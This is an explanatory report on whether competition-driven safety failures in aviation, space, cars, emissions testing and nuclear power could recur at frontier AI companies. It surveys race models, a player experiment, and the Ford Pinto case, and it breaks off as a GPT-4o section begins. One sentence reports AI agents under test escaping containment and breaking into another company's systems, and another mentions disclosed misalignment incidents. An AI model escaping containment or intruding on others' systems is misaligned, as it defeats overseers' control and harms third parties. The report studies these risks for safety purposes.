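# Which competition-driven safety failures in other industries could recur in frontier AI

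## How to judge whether a safety failure in one industry could recur in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. The models learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, and people use them to write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Three American companies lead the field: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). They compete for the same customers, and people have long worried that this competition pushes them to release models before they know the models are safe.

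A competition-driven safety failure is harm from a product whose maker accepted more risk than it would have without pressure from a rival. Carmakers, aircraft builders, drug companies and social media firms have all sold unsafe products while competing with rivals. These cases are useful because AI has few accidents of its own to study, but their lessons transfer only if the conditions that produced the failure are also present in AI. In *Mission critical* (2023), a British policy briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute looked to medicines, food, finance, transport and energy for ideas about AI, but conceded that there was "no perfect analogue".

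### The race at the end of 2026

The leading models have similar scores on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. Part of that gap comes from Artificial Analysis's move to harder tests in late October. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old tests, though 祁 thinks the new ones are the fairer measure.

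Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its files and run it, and its maker cannot recall it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December Kimi performed as well as the best public closed model had 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The closed models' true lead may be longer, since companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months in September. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that models this close and this cheap threaten the leaders' profit margins.

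AI developers are releasing new models more often. Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 flagships in the first 265 days of the year, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Anthropic averaged one every 33 days and OpenAI one every 44, for a combined average of one every 19 days. A chart in the same article puts the combined interval at 73 days in 2023. Japan's Nikkei, which counted differently, found 44 days between new models from American and Chinese developers since April, a third of the earlier interval, according to 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026).

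Model releases also cluster. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days at the start of September. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said everyone was speeding up, partly because people were back from their summer holidays. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other, which Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) described as part of a price war. This timing doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test, because a company can also hold back a finished model and release it on the same day as a rival's.

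Customers reward AI labs for releasing models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put a model's half-life at six weeks and show most traffic going to models less than two months old.

Investors, for their part, have paid for growth that has not happened yet. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, with both growing by roughly half each quarter. Anthropic has sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI, whose operating losses were 24 times as large, still depends on private money. Both have promised to buy staggering amounts of computing power: $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter whose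 figures deserve some caution. At third-quarter rates that is thirteen years of Anthropic's revenue and nearly nineteen of OpenAI's. A company with bills like that can't comfortably sit out a release cycle. (Pejic and Parekh both call the contest a two-horse race. They disagree about the second horse, which is Google for Pejic and OpenAI for Parekh.)

Some evidence suggests that AI companies do not always race as fast as they can. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), written in mid-August, describes a lull at the frontier and compares it to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, and the September rush began two weeks later.

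### Four questions to ask of every case

One test is whether competition caused the failure or it would have happened anyway. Organizations without rivals can also rush. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the Chernobyl disaster to the Soviet Politburo's demand for faster construction of nuclear plants, although the Politburo had no competitor in supplying Ukraine's power. Good evidence that competition was the cause would show a rival's move, a decision that changed because of it, and how that decision led to the harm. General pressure is weak evidence because nearly every firm is under some.

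One test is whether the conditions that led to the failure are also present at AI companies. Surface similarities are easy to find, but they don't show that the causes are the same. A car and a chatbot can both be released too early for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one cause won't address the other.

Whether a safety failure could recur in AI depends partly on detectability and patchability. Detectability is how soon, and how surely, someone can notice harm and trace it to the product that caused it. Patchability is how easily the maker can remotely repair a product already in use. AI companies can easily patch a model that runs on their own computers, but they can hardly patch copies once the model's files are public. If most users leave a model within a few months, a bad model soon does less damage, but a harm that takes a year to appear will surface when hardly anyone still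 uses the model that caused it.

Whether a safety failure could recur in AI depends partly on who could impose a remedy. The law requires an authority to approve a new medicine before its maker sells or releases it. For frontier AI, Siegler could point in August only to measures still being developed: a White House plan to vet models before wide release, and a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-wide body to test them.

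### Normalization of deviance

The fullest recent attempt to apply lessons from past disasters to AI companies relies on one concept from sociology, normalization of deviance, which is the gradual acceptance of a known hazard because it has not yet caused a disaster. Diane Vaughan developed the concept in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. For years engineers had recorded erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's boosters, but each safe flight made the erosion look more tolerable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in freezing weather. By then they had to show that the launch was unsafe, whereas once someone would have had to show that it was safe.

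The managers believed the launch was safe, and nobody knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. This affects which remedies could work, because the threat of a fine may deter someone who knowingly takes such a risk but does little to deter someone who sincerely sees no danger.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) look for four mechanisms from this literature in the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an old design that Boeing had reworked to compete with Airbus. They then look for the same four mechanisms at AI companies.

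Production pressure makes safety work feel like an obstacle. At NASA the pressure came from a slipping launch schedule, and at AI companies it comes from commercial rivals and from the contest between the United States and China. Past success creates false assurance when people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Barkett and colleagues see this when a company releases a model, nothing terrible happens, and the company believes this validates both the model and the tests.

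Structural secrecy occurs when the way an organization is divided keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even though no one means to hide anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small anomalies informally, so knowledge of the plant's real condition never reached anyone with the authority to act on it. The same problem would occur at an AI company if a safety team's findings didn't reach the people who decide whether to release a model. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and AI companies likewise write, run and enforce their own safety policies.

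The evidence for these parallels is uneven. Published documents show that companies write their own safety rules. The claim that warnings get lost inside companies rests largely on the testimony of people who quit, who may well be right but are not a random sample of staff. False assurance depends on a record without incidents, which AI no longer has. Barkett and colleagues themselves cite an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped containment and broke into another company's systems.

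A bigger problem for studying competition is that only one of the three disasters, the 737 MAX, involved a commercial rival. Barkett and colleagues attribute *Challenger* to schedule pressure and Three Mile Island to complexity and bad habits. They make a decent case that organizations under pressure drift into unsafe practices, but they don't show that rivalry caused the pressure or that removing the rival would have removed it.

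### Lessons from accident research

Kroll and colleagues start from systems safety, a branch of engineering which holds that safety depends on the whole system, including people and incentives, and cannot be inferred from the quality of the parts. They list six lessons that they think AI developers have failed to learn.

| Lesson | Accidents behind it | What Kroll and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
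| Organizations underrate risk | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Test scores stand in for safety |
| Incentives beat caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Targets reward releases and growth; safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush eats the margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Talk of an "AI race"; trial versions become infrastructure |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms |
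| Safe parts can make an unsafe whole | Chernobyl, many security breaches | Filters and guard models replace control of the whole system |
| Blame slides down to the user | Uber's self-driving car, Air France 447 | A "human in the loop" carries the liability |

The bank's risk staff found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank badly, and they then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and it collapsed after a run.

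Kroll and colleagues also describe a case in which the technology industry learned to slow itself down. Large internet companies practise "site reliability engineering", whose main tool is the error budget, the amount of downtime that managers agree in advance to allow a service. If the service exceeds its budget, engineers can delay new launches, and a manager who overrides them has to go through a formal review afterwards. This works because leaders committed themselves before they came under pressure, and because the company itself loses money and reputation when there is an outage. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

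Barkett and colleagues worry about catastrophe, while Kroll and colleagues reject talk of "existential risk" from AI and focus on present harms to people. Because their concerns differ, it is mildly reassuring that they find the same faults in AI companies. But both groups rely on the same book by Vaughan and have three of their main disaster examples in common, so their agreement is far from independent confirmation.

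### The trouble with starting from disasters

Both comparisons start from failures and work backwards, so they leave out firms that raced just as hard and hurt nobody. Suppose a hundred firms build something dangerous, five of them cause a disaster, and investigators find intense production pressure at all five. The five accident reports would be the same regardless of how many of the other ninety-five firms were under the same pressure, but that number determines how strongly pressure is linked to disaster. If all ninety-five were under pressure, a firm under pressure has a one in twenty chance of disaster, the same as the overall rate, whereas if only five were, the chance is one in two.

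Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them more thoroughly than intact organizations allow, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of thirty-three studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review is weaker evidence than it seems, because it collected studies that applied the concept of normalized deviance, and people who look for it tend to find it. A better corrective is the research on "high-reliability organizations" that Kroll and colleagues draw on, which studies organizations that do dangerous work and mostly avoid disaster. These organizations pay attention to small irregularities and value maintenance as well as novelty. Even their clean records prove little, though, because, as Kroll and colleagues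 note, a lack of problems does not demonstrate safety.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Inspectors can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all. AI companies employ large safety teams and talk about these dangers constantly, which NASA and Boeing did not do at a comparable stage. The argument also groups companies with states, whose incentives differ. Most seriously, the full evidence for normalization exists only after the disaster. Until then, departing researchers and rewritten safety policies are equally consistent with drift and with an organization learning from experience.

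Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from drift. The leading companies publish safety policies that state which safeguards they will have in place before they build or release a more capable model, and they revise these policies from time to time. A researcher could classify each revision as stricter or looser and compare it with a timeline of safety incidents and findings and a timeline of rivals' moves. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety evidence, and the danger thresholds should become stronger or more precise. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should loosen over the years, and clauses that let a company relax its rules to keep up with a rival should become entrenched. Barkett and colleagues have not run this test, though the revision histories are public.

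Checking whether a company revised its safety policy soon after a competitor's move is a good idea, but it is hard to apply. 新智元 found that a new flagship model came out about every six days worldwide, counting the main Chinese developers. At that rate, nearly any revision will fall within a week or two of some competitor's move, so judging by timing alone would implicate every company. The judgment has to rest mostly on whether the change loosened or tightened the policy, and on the reasons the company gave. Even a loosening is ambiguous, because the company may have honestly learned that an early rule was too strict. Safety evidence can also arrive in the same weeks as competing releases. In late September, Last Week in AI (2026) reported a run of rival releases from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside OpenAI's disclosure of nine incidents of misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers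 did not intend. Any policy that OpenAI rewrote that autumn could have been a response to either the releases or the incidents.

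## Whether competition makes firms less safe

Accident reports cannot settle whether competition makes firms less safe, because nobody investigates firms that competed and hurt no one. Economists instead build mathematical models of races and collect data on whole industries, including firms where nothing went wrong. Most of the models predict that competing firms will take more risk than a firm without rivals would. The data are more mixed. Garages that test car emissions cheat more when they have more competitors, but American airlines did not become more dangerous when the government let them compete freely.

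### A race between two firms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum called µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

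In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on its enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two firms compete with µ and enmity both at 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose total safety, there is no disaster, and each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one firm then lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Even with a 10% chance of disaster, its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other firm therefore lowers its safety level too, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. They stop there because a further cut to 0.4 would reduce a firm's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. Each firm still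 has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 50% and each firm's expected payoff has halved.

The general rule comes from comparing the gain and loss from a tiny cut in safety, ε. With n teams, the cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level s times the enmity e, so the gain is εse/µ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The two are equal when s = µ/(en). If this value is above 1, the teams choose total safety. The table starts from the example above and changes one thing in each row.

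| Case | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1, nobody knows any capability | 0.5 | 50% |
| Five teams | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| µ = 2, so skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less | 1 | 0% |
| Each team knows its own capability | varies | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's capability | varies | 67% |

In the model, making everyone's capability public surprisingly increases the danger, because the leader knows how far ahead it is and cuts its safety until the runner-up has no reason to chase it. With enmity at 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. AI companies publish their test scores, and the three leaders are within three points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index. Such close scores may be a bad sign, but nobody knows how to convert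 an index point into the model's units, or how much speed an AI company gains by skipping a precaution.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and it leaves out regulators, customers who might avoid a dangerous product, and a second product whose sales could suffer if a firm became known for carelessness. It does show that firms can end up with a risk none of them wanted, even if nobody is stupid or malicious. The size of that risk depends entirely on numbers that Armstrong and colleagues had to make up.

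### The number of rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes "doom". In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

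The model also has a critical market size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for a firm but firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result and calls the zone where this happens the "suicide region".

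Better-funded firms always reach AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical size, they can also spend enough on safety to lower the risk of doom, but above it the same funding raises that risk. A government that restricted computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe.

The argument that competition makes firms less safe depends on safety and speed competing for the same resources. They do when a company decides whether to spend another month on testing. They compete less when safety research also improves the product, for example by making a model follow instructions more reliably, which makes it easier to sell.

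Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of firms a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that risk is highest with two firms and that additional rivals make every firm more careful, as long as the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. In this model, each firm decides how loosely to restrict its technology, and the least cautious firm determines the risk for everyone. Looser restrictions improve a firm's chance of winning, but a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more firms. The benefit of slightly looser restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms. This expression equals 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five.

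The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can, so a team in a crowded race worries less about its own carelessness because it will probably lose. In Polborn's model, a reckless firm can destroy everyone without winning, so even a firm that expects to lose has reason to worry about its own carelessness. Nobody has measured which model fits AI better, and a confident claim that five AI companies are more dangerous than three has little support. There is more agreement that two rivals are more dangerous than one developer working alone.

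Polborn also found that all the firms end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the preferences of the firm most willing to take risks. If a small technological lead almost guarantees winning, every firm drops all its restrictions, even when they all fear the catastrophe far more than they value the prize.

### Releasing early, or letting the other firm go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a finished AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it now and release it later. A safe product earns money, while an unsafe one causes great harm, and the firm pays for part of it. A firm that releases before its rival keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

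Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns a firm 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it 4.5, and testing finds every fault. Releasing without a test then loses 0.1 on average (0.8 minus 0.9), so the two firms would do best if both waited. But suppose also that there is a 72% chance that both products are safe, and that a firm that releases early keeps 70% of the market instead of 50%. Releasing early then brings an expected gain of 0.144 (0.2 × 0.72), which is more than the loss of 0.1, so each firm releases at once, whatever the other does.

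If an early firm keeps only 60% of the market, the gain falls to 0.072 and neither firm would move first. But if one does, the other follows, because it can then share the market and the expected loss, which is now only 0.05 each. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. The firms could equally both wait, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If an early firm keeps 55%, both wait.

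In the same model, competition can also delay releases. When testing is poor and the two products are alike, a firm learns most about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. Each firm therefore wants the other to release first, and fewer release early than would be best for the two together. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the firms shift from racing to waiting for each other. When that chance is high enough, both test first and release later only if they find no fault.

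Both results assume that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers but wrong for an open-weight model. Removing the rival doesn't guarantee safety either, because in the same economic model a monopolist also releases too early if it pays for too little of the harm.

Developing AI may be dangerous even before release. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that raise the risk of disaster as long as either keeps developing, and that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop within a limited time. If they find out slowly, a firm gains little by stopping, and both may race until disaster comes. Learning quickly that a rival has stopped therefore helps in this model, although knowing a rival's capabilities is dangerous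 in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms pause when their technology is only a little more advanced than safety research can handle, and race when it is far more advanced. This danger remains even if safety research moves almost as fast as development can.

### An experiment with 338 players

Models assume that people respond to incentives in a calculating way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies.

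In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received 100 points, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds. But a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. That risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

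People played about as safely with a maximum of 90% as with 60%, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would play more safely with 90%. The difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. Players' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

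The researchers devised the analyses behind the findings about rivalry after these predictions failed. In a simple regression, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when a rival had just done so. In a fuller regression, they were a little under twice as high. People seem to copy each other's risk-taking, although the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis that the researchers had planned in advance.

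The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices has weaker support. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant with one set of controls (p = 0.048) and not significant with another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe instead rose with the size of the lead.

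A bigger problem is that every group had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. The unsafe option also had a higher payoff in every round, so people might well have chosen it without a rival.

### Garages, airlines and nuclear plants

Emissions testing in New York provides much better evidence. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests by 11,423 private shops between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so shops could compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same shop the next year, and a mechanic could often get a polluting car to pass by erasing its fault codes before the test.

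Each additional shop within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for mileage, model, age and area. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor led shops to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Shops that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other shops were nearby, which makes it hard to attribute the leniency to some other feature of crowded neighbourhoods. New shops were more lenient than established ones, and competition made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch shops.

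Competition was probably not the main reason for the cheating, however. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Those estimates come from an older kind of test that is easier to rig, but an extra one in a hundred for each new competitor still looks like a modest addition to a problem that would exist anyway. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports a study of on-road emissions that also linked fiercer competition to more cheating among carmakers.

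When the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, many people feared that price wars would lead airlines to cut maintenance. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, found no decline in safety afterwards, and even weak signs that accident rates had improved relative to their earlier trend. However, Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, some later studies found that safety improved as profits rose, while others found that it declined.

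If Rose is right, financial trouble at a firm is a bigger worry than the number of rivals it has. Competition can cause that trouble, but so can a recession or bad management. A correlation between financial trouble and accidents also cannot show which came first, since accidents cost money too.

Nuclear power is perhaps the most reassuring case. When several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the plants produced more power. A likely reason is that a plant earns nothing while it is shut down after a fault, and the new owners could no longer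 pass that cost on to customers.

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined how the aviation industry was adopting AI and found little sign of a race to the bottom. The industry was moving slowly and cautiously, under a regulator that must certify any system on which a flight depends. Frontier AI companies have no comparable regulator, so the finding may not apply to them.

### When competition lowers safety

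Customers' interests explain much of the difference between the airlines and the emissions-testing garages. Airline passengers want to survive the flight, and crashes are widely reported. Drivers want their cars to pass the emissions test even if they pollute, because other people breathe the exhaust. Competition gives customers more of what they want, which includes safety only when they can see the danger and it threatens them personally.

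People who use AI can easily compare prices and test scores, but they can hardly tell how likely a model is to help a criminal or to misbehave in some rare situation. Some would welcome a model that refuses fewer requests. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will notice, though, and may well switch to a competitor. So competition should push AI companies to fix the failures that annoy paying customers, but do much less to reduce harm to everyone else.

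Competition is also less dangerous when the seller bears the loss, as the owner of an idle reactor does. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm should pay for only part of the harm it causes, because it collects only part of the benefits. If customers gain as much as the firm earns, it should pay for half the harm. A firm cannot pay for a catastrophe that kills everyone, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability could still help, because the same flaw might instead cause a disaster that the firm survives and pays for.

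Competition does not encourage every kind of profitable misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows in theory that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct, for instance if firms specialize in response to a new competitor, or if the people who would have to carry out the misconduct react emotionally to it.

The remaining unknown is the value of being first in AI. Vercel's data suggest that the advantage fades quickly, since most traffic goes to models less than two months old, and an early firm that keeps only slightly more than half of the market has little reason to skip its tests. But Choi and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a company uses its best model to build the next one faster. A lead gained this way could grow even as customers switch between models, and being first would then be worth much more than the traffic figures suggest.

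## Launch dates set by a rival: the Ford Pinto and GPT-4o

In the late 1960s, Ford believed it needed to bring out a small car quickly. Americans who wanted one were buying imports such as the Volkswagen Beetle, the Toyota Corolla and the Datsun 510, and General Motors and American Motors were both working on their own. Lee Iacocca, the executive behind Ford's Pinto, wanted a car for the 1971 model year that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The Pinto went on sale on 11 September 1970, the day after General Motors introduced the Chevrolet Vega.

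OpenAI's timing was just as tight in May 2024, when it launched its GPT-4o model the day before Google's annual developer conference. For both the Pinto and GPT-4o, the launch date explains less than people usually think. The popular accounts are nearly the same, and partly true: a company hurries to beat a competitor and skimps on testing, and customers die.

### A car in 25 months

Ford took about 25 months to get the Pinto from conception to delivery, when the industry average was 43. It saved time by having toolmakers start on the production machinery while engineers were still developing the car, steps that carmakers usually took in sequence. This froze the basic design before crash testing was over. By one account, $200 million of tooling was almost complete when tests exposed a serious fault in the fuel tank. This was a sunk design commitment, an early choice so expensive to reverse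 that people work around later safety problems instead of removing them.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes the fault in detail. In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles an hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

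According to the court, Ford styled the Pinto before engineering it, and the styling dictated where the fuel tank went. The tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash, and a line of exposed bolt heads just ahead of it could puncture it. In Ford's own crash tests, tanks broke open at 21 miles an hour. Ford could have stiffened the rear of the car for $4.20, smoothed the axle housing for $2.10, improved the bumper for $2.60, and added eight inches of crush space for $6.40. Together, these changes would have cost $15.30, less than 1% of the car's price, and kept the tank safe in a crash like Grimshaw's.

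Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew all this and went ahead to save money. But an appeal court has to read the evidence in favour of whoever won at trial, so the ruling gives the plaintiffs' best case rather than a neutral history.

Lee and Ermann (1999), two sociologists, give a more forgiving account in *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative*. When Ford designed the Pinto, no federal standard covered fuel leaks in rear-end crashes. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed one in January 1969 and a much stricter one in August 1970, the month production began. Ford's engineers were still working out how to run rear-end crash tests, and many thought the results inconclusive. Some also distrusted the proposed fixes. Harold MacDonald, who oversaw the car's design, had lost his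 father in a fuel-tank fire and thought a tank above the axle would be more dangerous because it was closer to the passengers.

Ford left the Pinto's fuel tank unchanged after the launch, when it no longer had a deadline to meet. In October 1971, the month Grimshaw's Pinto left the factory, Ford's managers considered several modifications and decided to wait until NHTSA settled its rule. NHTSA finished the rule in 1973 but applied it only to 1977 models, and Ford kept selling Pintos with the vulnerable tank through the 1976 model year. The rush to beat the imports may explain why the tank was badly placed in 1970, but it can't explain why Ford didn't protect it for the next six years. Price competition might explain that, since Iacocca's $2,000 ceiling made it hard to justify the cost of any part, but it would call for a different remedy than launch-date pressure.

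Ford's recall office began receiving reports of burned Pintos in 1973. It reviewed them twice and found no grounds for a recall, because its procedures required either many failures or a clear link to a design defect. In 1974 NHTSA also turned down a petition for a recall. It did not open an investigation until August 1977, the day after a press conference about an angry article in the magazine *Mother Jones*. In June 1978 Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos and their Mercury twins and fitted a plastic shield to protect the tank. The California Court of Appeal put the cost of adding such a shield during production at $2.35.

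### The memo and the fire deaths

According to the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for deaths and injuries was cheaper than fixing the Pinto. The evidence is a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby. They estimated that safer fuel systems would cost $11 each on 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million. They also estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries a year, which they valued at $49.5 million.

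The memo's calculations are real, but they were not about the Pinto. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz found that the memo covered American vehicles in general, dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end crashes, and ignored what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. Ford wrote it for NHTSA as part of its case against a stricter rule, and took the $200,000 value for a human life from NHTSA's own figures. The memo was written three years after the Pinto went on sale, so nobody can have used it to decide where to put the tank.

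Schwartz also compared the Pinto's safety record with those of other cars. In 1975 and 1976 the Pinto made up 1.9% of cars on American roads and was in 1.9% of fatal accidents involving a fire. Its overall death rate was about the same as that of the Vega, the AMC Gremlin and the Datsun 510, and clearly lower than that of the Corolla and the Beetle. *Mother Jones* had claimed that Pinto fires had killed 500 to 900 people. NHTSA counted 27 deaths up to mid-1977 in rear-end Pinto crashes with a fire, but did not work out how many of those people would have survived without the fire.

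These averages don't show that the fuel tank was safe, though. By Schwartz's figures, only 4% of fatal accidents involved a fire, and only 15% of those were rear-end crashes, or 0.6% of all fatal accidents. A car could double the number of people who burned to death in rear-end crashes and its overall death rate would barely change. The Pinto did somewhat worse than the average small car in that category. Schwartz thought the jury was right to hold Ford liable, but he found the $125 million in punitive damages it awarded (which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million) hard to justify.

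The Pinto had a real fault in a rare kind of crash, and the schedule probably made that fault harder to remove. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a widely read survey, uses a simpler and stronger version of this story to warn about AI races. The difference matters for what to do about AI because, as with *Challenger*, punishment works best on managers who know they are taking a risk. If Ford's managers had worrying test results and no agreed standard for judging them, somebody needed to set that standard before the tooling began. Lee Vinsel, who wrote a 2021 essay on the myth of the memo, made a similar complaint about loose comparisons. According to the summary in Bunk's *Lee Vinsel*, analogies between industries can be instructive, "but only if we do it right".

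### What happened before the launch of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a model for ChatGPT that handled speech and images as well as text. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's conference opened. OpenAI's reason for choosing that date is not public.

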